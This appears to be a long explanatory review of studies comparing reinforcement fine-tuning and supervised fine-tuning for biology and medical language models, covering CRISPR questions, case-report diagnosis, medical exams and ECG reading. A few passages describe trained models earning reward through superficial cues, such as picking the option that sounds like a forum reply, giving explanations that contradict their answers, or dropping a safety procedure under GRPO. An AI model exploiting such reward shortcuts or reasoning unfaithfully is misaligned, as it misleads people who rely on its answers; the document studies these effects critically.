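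SFT on the mailing list evidently did help a larger model. In *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*, a paper with several of the same authors, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on more than 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from the list. The fine-tuned model outperformed the original by 8% on basic gene-editing questions and by about 20% on questions from real research. The test was different, so the two sets of gains are not comparable.

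### New knowledge or more consistent answers

Yin and colleagues also measured pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts, for $k$ up to 16. The trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma and Llama stayed clearly ahead of the untrained versions at every $k$. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap narrowed as $k$ grew. The researchers conclude that Qwen2.5-7B acquired new knowledge, while Qwen2.5-1.5B mainly became more reliable at giving answers it could already produce.

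The first conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because each question has only five options. A model that picked letters at random would answer $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%, of questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts. If an untrained model still misses many questions after 16 attempts, it must be choosing the same wrong options repeatedly. Training changed which options the 7B model preferred, perhaps by teaching it some biology, or perhaps by teaching it what a correct option on this test tends to look like.

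The second possibility deserves attention because the correct option comes from a researcher's reply, while GPT-4o invented the other four. The difference in style is visible in several of the questions printed in the paper's appendix. One asks for the DNA sequence of a common CRISPR tool, and the correct option begins "Here you go!" and gives a link. In another, the correct option begins "I know from the Xenopus field", a reference to research on frogs, while all four wrong options are impersonal statements. A model could learn to pick the option that sounds like a forum reply and earn the same reward without the knowledge the question is meant to test. Testing the trained models on the options without the questions would show how much of the gain comes from such cues.

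The answer key also has problems. In one question, a researcher whose cells already carry two drug-resistance genes asks what other common marker could identify cells that have taken up a third piece of DNA, or whether to use GFP, a fluorescent protein. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B suggested hygromycin resistance, a standard choice here, but the key marks that wrong and GFP right. Another question asks which genes from other species might give people superhuman abilities, and the key's answer is spider genes. No filtering step checked whether the four distractors were false, so a model may sometimes lose points for a sound answer and the reasoning behind it.

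### Choosing among four trained models

The trained models had different strengths. Phi-4-mini did best on questions about screening, in which researchers switch off many genes to see which ones matter, but was weaker on assembling DNA for experiments. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were the opposite. The team therefore trained a router, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B that reads a question and picks which of four trained models should answer it. Its reward was 1 if the chosen model's answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. To save computing time, the team generated the four models' answers in advance.

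The router system reached 81.1%, about 4 points above the best single model and 2 above DeepSeek-R1. Router training also helped when the four candidates were the original, untrained models. A router built on the 1.5B model came to select mainly one candidate and gained little.

Routing can raise accuracy without changing a word of any explanation, because the reader simply gets whatever the chosen model wrote.

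### Ten answers that training corrected

The appendix lists ten questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, with both explanations for each. Some of the new explanations are better than the old ones, some are still flawed, and some state the answer without supporting it.

The clearest improvement is on a question about a software tool that rejected gene identifiers such as NM_004036.3. The untrained model suggested contacting the support team. The trained model gave a true and useful reason that leads to the answer: these are identifiers for messenger RNA, and the tool might need the gene's name instead. It then chose the matching option.

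On a question about the PAM, by contrast, training corrected the model's answer but not its explanation. The PAM is a short DNA sequence that Cas9 needs next to its target to cut. Researchers who want to insert a change supply a repair template, a piece of DNA for the cell to copy as it mends the cut. They often alter the PAM in the template so that Cas9 won't cut the repaired DNA again, and the correct option was to alter it for this reason. Before training, the model wrote that altering the PAM was not usually necessary or helpful, and it chose a wrong option consistent with that explanation. After training, it wrote that researchers typically do not alter the PAM, because this could prevent Cas9 from binding and cutting, but it then chose the correct option.

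That output earns all 3 points. Its explanation presents the fact that the change prevents another cut as an objection, although this is the purpose of the change and justifies the correct answer. The answer letter changed between the two outputs, but what the model wrote about the PAM hardly did.

The same thing happened with a question about primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start. The trained model's explanation supports option d, keeping the copied fragments shorter than 800 base pairs, but its answer is e, the correct option, which gives a different recommendation about primer design.

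Most of the remaining explanations restate the chosen option or add general remarks to it. When asked how to handle duplicate guide RNAs in an analysis, the trained model wrote that it was crucial to manage them properly, which would fit nearly any of the options. In the frog example, it wrote "I have knowledge from the Xenopus field", presenting a researcher's experience as its own.

Ten examples are too few to show how common each pattern is. The answer improved in all ten, so they include no cases where a correct answer became wrong, or where the model was right both times but explained itself worse after training. The PAM and primer questions do show that the reward can raise accuracy while leaving a false explanation in place.

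### Three experts and 35 harder questions

Yin and colleagues used 35 questions labelled medium or hard for the comparison with people. They describe the questions as chosen to be challenging and diverse in the main text, but as randomly selected in the appendix. A program assigned the difficulty labels based on features such as keywords, question length and conditional clauses, so "hard" does not mean that people had found a question hard.

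Three specialists in CRISPR and molecular biology had 60 minutes to answer all 35 questions without outside sources, and had to justify each answer in writing. Each AI system answered the set three times. Every row of the table therefore covers 105 answers.

| | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 73.3 | 77 |
| Router over four trained models | 67.6 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 | 69 |
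| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 61.9 | 65 |

The three AI systems rank in the same order as on the full test. But the router beats DeepSeek-R1 by two answers, and the experts beat the router by six. With only 35 different questions, gaps of this size could easily be chance. The experts' score also isn't an upper limit on what specialists know, because they had less than two minutes per question and any answer that disagreed with the original forum reply was marked wrong.

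A human expert also assessed the explanations, and the team sorted them into three groups. The published examples come from the router system.

- **Correct reasoning.** One question asked about GFP as a control, to check whether cells had taken up new DNA. The system and the human expert both recommended adding a separate piece of DNA that carries the GFP gene, and both gave reasons based on normal laboratory practice.
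- **Partly wrong reasoning.** Asked about the results of a screening experiment, the system correctly chose "off-target effects", meaning edits at unintended places in the DNA, but described the biological mechanism wrongly.
- **Completely wrong reasoning.** Guide RNA can sometimes direct Cas9 to cut the DNA that encodes the guide itself. A question asked how this affects homologous recombination, a process by which cells repair DNA using a matching copy. The explanation claimed that the process would stop completely. The system's answer, which was correct, was that it would only become less frequent.

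Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of explanations in each group. At least two of the router's 71 correct answers had faulty explanations, but the total could be a handful or several dozen. That total matters at least as much as the 67.6% accuracy to someone deciding whether to rely on such a system in a laboratory.

The study also has no ratings of the models' explanations from before training, so the sorting can show that the trained system sometimes reasons badly, but not whether training made its reasoning better or worse. A fair test would have had experts rate explanations from both versions of a model without knowing which was which. For a different comparison, Qu and colleagues did have three experts score answers from their CRISPR assistant, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo without knowing the source. The experts rated the assistant's reasoning 15% higher than GPT-4o's,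 but the assistant combined a literature search, GPT-4o and the model fine-tuned on the mailing list, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the system may sometimes reach a correct answer by chance or from superficial cues, and they call for training that supervises the reasoning as well as the outcome. Among other things, they suggest a reward that penalises inconsistent reasoning. Such a penalty could have applied to the PAM and primer explanations, which contradict the chosen answer, but it would not apply to a false explanation that is consistent with the answer.

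### Later work

Later biology papers have used parts of the approach but have not repeated the experiment. *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026) groups the gene-editing benchmark with exam-style tests of biological knowledge, although the benchmark's creators presented it as an alternative to exams. *GenomeQA* tests how well general-purpose models interpret raw DNA sequences, and it includes no model trained on the mailing-list questions.

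*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) is closer in method. In one of its tasks, a model receives a disease, a cell type, five candidate genes and numerical data on healthy and diseased cells, and has to name the target gene. Training starts with SFT and continues with GRPO. During GRPO, the model is rewarded for naming the correct gene and for giving a reasoning trace followed by an answer in the expected format, with an extra reward for staying under 1,024 tokens.

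## Where expert-style traces come from and what they add

In the gene-editing study, the reinforcement fine-tuned models never saw the experts' explanations. Many other projects do train on explanations, called reasoning traces, which are the text between a question and its final answer. An expert-style trace is written by a specialist or by a language model told to reason like one. Traces from specialists and models can look very similar, but they differ in cost and in the mistakes they contain.

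### Three sources

New writing by specialists is the most expensive source. For the MedCaseReasoning dataset, described below, physicians took 10 to 20 minutes to check each case they reviewed. At that pace, reviewing alone would take about 2,200 to 4,400 hours for the 13,092 training cases. Text that specialists have already written for each other, such as the gene-editing forum replies, costs almost nothing but often leaves out the argument.

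Published papers contain more argument, and a language model can extract it cheaply, but the extraction adds errors. In *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) built a collection of 32,557 records from scientific papers, each with a technical problem, the solution chosen and the authors' rationale for it. In a first version, only about 16% of the rationales were clearly distinct from the solution, so a second model rewrote the records. A language model then compared a sample with the source paragraphs and judged about 74% of the rationales to be the authors' own justification and 62% of the records to be fully correct. The rationale is the hardest part to recover because authors often leave their reasons implicit.

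The third source is a stronger model. Developers prompt it to work through the questions and train a smaller model on the resulting traces, a practice known as distillation. This needs no specialist, but the traces can be fluent and wrong. The usual safeguard is rejection sampling, which keeps only the traces that reach the correct answer. For *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), the open model QwQ-32B answered 1,800 economics questions, and only 868 traces passed this filter. The filter removes the questions on which the smaller model most needs help and, as with STaR, still keeps some traces with bad reasoning.

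Stricter filtering of traces helps. *MedAction* (2026), a study of diagnosis over several turns, compared SFT on traces that reached the correct diagnosis with SFT on traces filtered turn by turn. Filtering turn by turn gave all four base models a better start, and most of the advantage remained after reinforcement learning. *MedCEG* (2025) instead constrains how the traces are written. A large model turns a graph of medical evidence into prose, so the steps are fixed in advance.

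Traces from a stronger model aren't always better for training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned mathematics better from their own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's. The suggested reason is that a stronger model uses different notation and a different level of detail, so the smaller model has to learn a new style and a new skill at the same time.

### MedCaseReasoning: reasons taken from case reports

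A case report is a published account of a patient with a rare or puzzling illness. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 98,994 case reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the reports' authors had weighed several diagnoses. OpenAI's o4-mini split each report into a case presentation that stops before the diagnosis, a numbered list of the reports' authors' diagnostic reasons, and the final diagnosis. Automatic filters then removed cases with too little detail, no real alternative diagnoses, or text that didn't match the source, leaving 14,489.

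Four physicians checked 100 of these. They found no invented details in 98%, and judged the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93%. In 92%, the diagnosis matched the article and a reader could reasonably infer it from the case presentation.

A numbered list of points and quotations doesn't read like reasoning, so a language model "stitches" it into continuous text without adding anything. A stronger model might add its own medical knowledge at this stage, so Wu and colleagues had each model stitch the traces it would later be trained on.

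They also used the extracted reasons to score models. If $R_i$ is the set of reasons in report $i$ and $T_i$ the set of reasons in the model's trace, then reasoning recall over $N$ cases is

$$RR=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|R_i\cap T_i|}{|R_i|}.$$

A model whose trace includes two of a report's four reasons scores 50% on that case. An LLM judge, again o4-mini, decides whether each reason appears in the trace. A physician agreed with 84 of 89 of its decisions.

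In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia for three reasons: they had ruled out a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and other illness or substance use. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned one of these reasons and gave the wrong diagnosis. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it mentioned all three and answered schizophrenia.

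The same trace also contains a mistake. It cites low tacrolimus levels to rule out graft rejection caused by missed doses, but missed doses would produce low levels. The trace still scores 100% because recall counts only the report's reasons. Longer traces also tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and recall across models.

Wu and colleagues ran SFT on three models and tested them on 897 cases. MedReason-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had already trained on model-written medical traces. The last column gives pass@10.

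| Model | Reasoning recall (%) | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | Accuracy, ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 → 48.5 | 16.1 → 27.8 | 33.2 → 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 → 48.6 | 17.4 → 24.9 | 28.7 → 42.5 |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7 → 52.2 | 24.8 → 30.3 | 38.2 → 50.1 |

The average relative gain was 29% for recall and 41% for ten-attempt accuracy, though the paper's abstract swaps these two figures. Ten-attempt accuracy also rose by 5 to 13 points on 302 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine that were not in the training data, so the improvement was not limited to the dataset used for training.

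Recall and accuracy don't always increase together. Llama's recall rose by 3.4 points, within the margin of error, while its accuracy on one attempt rose by nearly 12 points. Earlier training on model-written traces made MedReason-8B more accurate than Llama but lowered its recall. This suggests that the source of the traces matters if the aim is for a model to reason as clinicians do, not only to reach their diagnosis.

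Part of the recall gain may come from the scoring method. If any of a model's ten attempts at a case led to a correct diagnosis, Wu and colleagues scored a trace from a correct attempt, so a more accurate model had more of its successful traces scored. They also didn't train a model on the same cases with only the diagnoses, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy gain came from the reasons.

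### Traces as a cold start

The most common way to use traces in reinforcement learning is a cold start, a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning begins. Kang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a cold start in *Large Language Model–Enhanced Drug Repositioning Knowledge Extraction via Long Chain-of-Thought* to teach Qwen2.5-7B to find facts that might suggest new uses for existing drugs. The model reads an abstract from the medical database PubMed, labels items such as drugs, diseases and genes, and links them in triplets such as "metformin treats diabetes".

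DeepSeek-R1, prompted to act as a biomedical annotation specialist, labelled 10,000 abstracts. Three human annotators reviewed 1,000 of them, of which 800 were used for GRPO and 200 for testing. The other 9,000, with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and no human review, were used for the cold start. Training took about 40 hours on eight graphics cards and cost around $140.

The scores below are F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds.

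| Training | Items, F1 (%) | Triplets, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 18.0 |
| GRPO only | 72.9 | 48.3 |
| SFT only | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 81.5 | 69.0 |

Both stages clearly helped, and the final model roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 on triplets. But the GRPO-only model learned from 800 abstracts, while the full model had another 9,000. The full model's advantage could come from the traces, the extra labelled answers, or both. Extraction also has a fixed list of categories and a strict output format, which are easier to learn from examples than by trial and error.

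### Traces as hints after failure

A cold start trains the model to copy traces even for questions it can already solve. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) introduce a method, RGPO, that uses traces only for questions the model can't yet solve.

1. The model attempts every question without help, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it.
2. If all its attempts at a question fail, the next pass through the data also includes attempts that start with the first part of a reference solution as a hint. Each further failure reveals another part, and each success takes one away.
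3. The software keeps a hinted answer only if it earns a higher reward than every unhinted attempt.
4. The model then trains on the kept answer as a response to the original question, with the hint removed, so that it doesn't come to rely on hints.

With four unhinted attempts per question, the hints tend to shrink once the model's chance of success on a single attempt passes about 16%, which gives it an even chance of succeeding at least once. The model never trains on the reference text. STaR also used hints and removed them afterwards, but its hint was the correct answer.

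Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 16.1% before training, 19.7% after plain GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. The best earlier method that uses outside guidance reached 21.8%.

A simulation with deliberately flawed references shows why the third step matters. The references were wrong about three of the eight kinds of hard decision the problems required. RGPO still reached 99.5% on hard test problems, while training directly on the references stalled at 12.8%. Without the reward check, RGPO did no better than direct training. When the model always saw the full reference during training, it learned to copy the answer, and its accuracy fell to chance when the reference was removed.

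The check compares rewards, so it can reject a false step only if that step leads to a wrong answer, which is less likely on multiple-choice questions. Phan and colleagues did not test the method on medicine or a similar specialist field.

### No traces at all

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained the medical model AlphaMed without traces. An output earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the correct letter in the required format and 0 otherwise. The training set was about 19,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA.

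The table compares the smaller AlphaMed with its starting model and with two models trained on distilled traces. HuatuoGPT-o1 also began as Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers ran SFT on traces from GPT-4o, then reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. The m1 model was trained only with SFT, on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Llama-3.1-8B | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | m1-7B | AlphaMed-8B |
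|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7 | 55.4 | 53.1 | 58.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 22.1 |

AlphaMed scores highest on every test, though it leads m1 by less than one point on two of them. In a later re-test by other researchers, *CasePlay* (2026), AlphaMed also scored higher than HuatuoGPT-o1, averaging 57.1% against 50.7% over seven tests.

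So a model can do well on medical exams without copying anyone's reasoning. We can't tell from these results whether traces would have improved AlphaMed further, because the three models differ in much more than their traces. For instance, HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained on MedQA and MedMCQA questions rewritten as open-ended ones, while AlphaMed was trained on them in the multiple-choice form that the tests use.

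The exams may also require less reasoning than they appear to. Liu and colleagues trained one version of AlphaMed on just 2,400 questions that Llama had already answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. It matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on several tests, and they took this as a reason to doubt that high scores reflect genuine reasoning. AlphaMed began to write numbered steps without examples to copy, but Liu and colleagues did not score their quality.

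### Why a cold start helps in some studies and hurts in others

In *CasePlay*, a cold start using SFT on a small dataset built from case reports raised a raw pretrained Qwen model from 41.0% to 63.1%, and reinforcement learning added another 3.1 points. Some of the SFT gain probably came from learning to answer questions in the required format.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, found that reinforcement learning alone gave steadier progress and higher accuracy than SFT followed by reinforcement learning on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations such as how much fluid a 68 kg patient needs per hour. They show this comparison only as training curves, and suggest that SFT may have interfered with the model's general reasoning ability.

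Their cold start, however, used GPT-4o's traces for general medical questions rather than worked solutions to the benchmark's calculations, so it did not teach the task. *MedCalc-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did use the benchmark's worked solutions. Its 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% before training, 40.7% after SFT and 51.3% after GRPO. The Med-U1 model of the same size, trained without a cold start, scored 39.1%. Relevant traces are a likely reason for the difference but not the only one, because Wang and colleagues also rewarded correct formulas and did not test GRPO without SFT.

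A stronger base model and better answer keys may matter more than either choice. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, lists a result of 71.4% for Qwen3-8B after GRPO on recomputed answers.

Work on medical images also suggests that the match between traces and task matters. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a cold start improved results on question sets like those in training, with the largest gain on the set closest to the traces. On unfamiliar question sets, it lowered the average from 28.9% to 25.1%. Whether a cold start appears worthwhile may therefore depend on how closely the test questions resemble those in training.

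Poor traces can do damage that later reinforcement learning does not fully repair. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a video question-answering model got worse on three tests after SFT on noisy traces, and after reinforcement learning it was still well below a model trained without SFT. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025), SFT lowered a chest X-ray model's score from 0.362 to 0.282, and GRPO then raised it only to 0.346.

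By contrast, *X-Ragent* (2026), also on chest X-rays, found that GRPO did worse without SFT. Its model had to learn when to call outside tools, which a model may seldom do by chance without training. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) proposes measuring pass@k first, using SFT where the model rarely finds the answer even in many attempts, and then applying reinforcement learning. This rule fits most of these results. SFT is most useful where the model rarely succeeds, because GRPO gets no information about correctness from a group of answers that are all wrong. A model that already finds the answer some of the time has less to gain from SFT and may lose some of its existing ability.

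Reinforcement learning can also undo what a model learned from a good cold start. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles requests for repeat prescriptions. The model learned a careful safety procedure through SFT, and its score on high-risk cases rose from 0.151 to 0.195. GRPO then raised its overall score above the untrained model's, partly because the model asked fewer questions, but its high-risk score fell to 0.032.

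### The same examples with and without rationales

Most of these comparisons change the training examples along with the traces, but Cohen and Hope kept the examples fixed. They trained one version of a model to go straight from a problem to its solution, and another to write the rationale first and then the solution. Both versions went through SFT and then GRPO. The test used 156 problems from papers published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and GPT-5 scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without being shown which version had written each one.

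| Qwen3-32B | Before fine-tuning | Solutions only | Rationales and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
| Feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| Technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |

The version trained with rationales gave the better solution on 63% of problems, compared with 21% for the version trained without them. Neither version beat the original model. The rationales recovered about 63% of the novelty and technical detail lost in solution-only training, so they limited the damage from fine-tuning but did not add a new ability. The rationales made no significant difference on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

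The extracted rationales were often flawed, and cleaner ones might have helped more. The training texts were also short, averaging 38 words for a solution and 58 for a rationale, which may have taught models that normally reason at length to write less.

GPT-5 also scored the rationales in a larger run of the test. Qwen3-32B averaged 7.16 before fine-tuning and 4.87 after training on solutions alone. Training on scientists' own rationales as well raised the average to 6.38, still below the score before fine-tuning.

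## Accuracy compared with supervised fine-tuning

In the gene-editing study, reinforcement fine-tuning beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by more than 10 points. But the SFT models learned from forum replies that often gave no argument, so better training text might have narrowed the gap. Results like this depend heavily on how researchers set up SFT.

A fair comparison uses the same questions and the same sampling budget (the number of outputs the model may generate for training) for both methods. It also tunes the SFT settings carefully, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, because a badly tuned baseline makes the other method look better than it is. It states what text SFT used, since bare answers contain no reasoning to learn from, while traces from an expert or a stronger model carry knowledge that reinforcement fine-tuning never receives. The closest match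 is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct outputs, as in STaR, because both methods then use the same answer key.

### GRPO against rejection sampling on counting problems

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement fine-tuning on computer-generated counting problems. In one problem, the model must take the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652, which a model is far less likely to guess than the correct letter on a multiple-choice test.

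Chaudhry graded the problems by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts, and built three training sets: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model solved at least once but not every time. On the easy and mixed sets, each method used 19,200 sampled outputs. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, all of them came from the untrained model in advance, 192 per problem. For GRPO, 64 came from the model at each of 300 steps as it improved. Chaudhry also did 27 tuning runs for rejection-sampling fine-tuning but none for GRPO, which used a recipe from earlier work.

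The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

On the 73-problem set, GRPO also had more samples, 19,200 against 14,016. This can't explain much of its lead, which was nearly as large on the sets where the sample counts were equal.

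Most of GRPO's improvement came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the models trained by rejection sampling scored 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models scored 40.7% to 58.0%. On easy problems, all the models scored at least 92%. Part of the reason is that rejection sampling keeps few outputs for hard problems (595 of the 7,961 from the mixed set). Chaudhry did not test a version that keeps the same number of outputs per problem, which might have done better.

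Rejection-sampling fine-tuning did not catch up with GRPO when it trained only on the 73 problems that the model sometimes solved. The model scored 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set, a difference close to measurement noise. The experiment tested whether GRPO's advantage comes mostly from data selection, since GRPO learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves. Chaudhry had predicted in writing before training that using only these 73 problems would recover most of the gap.

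Fresh samples helped more. Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the 73 problems, sampling each time from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30% of the gap. GRPO also learned from wrong outputs, compared outputs within a group, drew new samples 300 times instead of three, and used a higher learning rate. These differences could explain the other 70%, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Chaudhry cites earlier studies in which filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when it drew new samples at every iteration, so this result doesn't apply to every version of rejection sampling.

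GRPO's outputs were also longer, and more of them were cut off at the limit of 4,352 tokens and counted as wrong, which works against GRPO. Even if every cut-off output from the rejection-sampling models counted as right and every one from the GRPO models counted as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

Chaudhry also trained two control models with the GRPO recipe and the mixed problems, but with rewards that did not depend on correctness. One model received a format-only reward for any output that stated an explicit final answer within the length limit, and the other received a random reward decided by a coin toss.

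The table reports accuracy under greedy decoding and under sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the model gives one fixed answer. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the score is the average over eight attempts. The last column is greedy accuracy on 500 school arithmetic problems that were not part of the training.

| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) | School arithmetic (%) |
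|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 88.0 |
| Correctness | 78.7 | 77.1 | 92.7 |
| Format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 93.2 |
| Random | 47.7 | 33.6 | 85.0 |

The greedy figure for the correctness reward comes from the run with the same random seed as the controls. The other two figures in that row are averages over three runs. Each control is a single run.

Only the correctness reward raised greedy accuracy on the counting problems, but the format-only reward raised sampled accuracy by nearly 18 points without any information about which answers were right. Before training, only 77% of the model's sampled outputs stated an explicit answer. For the rest, the scoring program usually took the last whole number in the text, which could be an intermediate result. Format-only training raised the share with an explicit answer to 99%, so the program more often scored the answer the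 model had reached.

The model's outputs probably also became less erratic. Its sampled accuracy went from 25 points below its greedy accuracy to 3 points below, as would happen if sampling led it away from its most probable answer less often. The format-only model did better under sampling than any of the models trained by rejection sampling, which scored 51.2% to 58.5%.

Training on counting problems with a correctness reward improved school arithmetic by about 5 points (arithmetic column), but the format-only model improved just as much. The gain therefore does not by itself show that learning to solve counting problems correctly improved reasoning in general.

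### Medical knowledge and medical reasoning

Medical exams mix questions that need several steps of inference with questions that need a single fact. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell them apart and applied it to 11 medical and scientific question sets. It labelled only 32.8% of the questions as mainly reasoning. The classifier agreed with expert labels 81% of the time, about as often as a second expert did, but a simple rule based on question length in words agreed 72% of the time. The split is therefore useful but rough, and it partly reflects question length.

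Thapa and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways. Their main SFT dataset, m23k, contains medical questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. For the second stage, they collected 7,627 reasoning questions that small models usually answered incorrectly. They trained one model on m23k combined with these questions and DeepSeek-R1 traces for them. For another, they took the model already trained on m23k and trained it further with GRPO, using only the answers to the new questions.

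| Training | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 48.4 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| None, asked to reason step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 | 51.6 |
| SFT on m23k, answers only | 52.5 | 38.3 | 47.8 |
| SFT on m23k, with traces | 60.5 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| SFT on m23k and the hard questions | 60.5 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| SFT on m23k, then GRPO on the hard questions | 63.6 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
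| GRPO only, on both sets of questions | 59.5 | 43.6 | 54.3 |

On reasoning questions, additional SFT and GRPO scored about the same, at 49.1% and 49.0%. GRPO's overall lead of 2 points came from the knowledge questions. This is surprising because the reward gives the model correct answer letters but no medical explanations. Thapa and colleagues suggest that GRPO trains the model to drop irrelevant or inaccurate reasoning. If so, the model already had many of the facts but didn't always use them.

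GRPO without SFT did worse than SFT with traces, whereas AlphaMed did well on medical exams without any traces. GRPO did beat answer-only SFT, so whether it outperformed SFT depended on what the SFT data contained. Traces do not always improve SFT, since on another dataset that Thapa and colleagues tested, SFT with traces scored 50.4% and answer-only SFT scored 51.6%.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. GRPO alone scored almost 10 points higher than the untrained model answering directly, but 2.7 points higher than the same model when prompted to reason step by step.

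Thapa and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from a bad start. They began each response with a sentence that leaned tentatively towards a wrong answer. This lowered the m23k model's accuracy from 56.1% to 45.3%. Adding the hard questions to its training gave 41.5% on this test with SFT and 47.2% with GRPO. The highest accuracy on the test, 53.8%, came from SFT alone when a quarter of the m23k traces began with such a false start and then corrected it.

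### Reading electrocardiograms

GRPO had a clearer advantage in a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Inversion of the T wave, one part of the trace, can mean that the heart muscle is short of blood (ischaemia), but it has many harmless causes. In *Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) created ECG-R1 by training Qwen2-VL-2B, which takes images and text, to answer yes or no from the recording and the accompanying notes. A response earned 1 point for the right format and, if the format was right, another for the correct answer. The correct answers came from coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries.

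The SFT models learned from traces that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct diagnosis and that clinicians then checked. Training used 70% of 12,917 cases from one Shanghai hospital, and testing used the rest and 1,356 cases from a second hospital. Sensitivity is the share of patients with ischaemia whom the model identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of patients without ischaemia whom the model identifies as not having it.

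| Training | Accuracy, first hospital (%) | Accuracy, second hospital (%) | Sensitivity, first hospital (%) | Specificity, first hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | not reported | 15.3 | 46.2 |
| SFT with LoRA | 62.7 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 69.4 |
| SFT, all weights | 68.5 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GRPO, all weights | 75.2 | 72.9 | 82.6 | 68.4 |

GRPO's lead again depends heavily on the baseline. GRPO beats SFT with LoRA by 12.5 points, but it beats SFT that trains all the weights, as GRPO did here, by 6.7. The untrained model's 31.3% is a poor baseline for measuring gains, because always answering "no" would be right about 52% of the time. A score that low suggests that many of the model's outputs contained no usable answer.

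SFT had higher specificity. Of every 100 patients without ischaemia at the first hospital, the GRPO model would wrongly flag about 32 and the better SFT model about 27. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade-off for a tool that should miss few cases, but their reward scores a missed case and a false alarm the same, so the training did not encourage that trade-off. GRPO ranked patients better overall, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.72, so its gain does not come only from answering "yes" more often.

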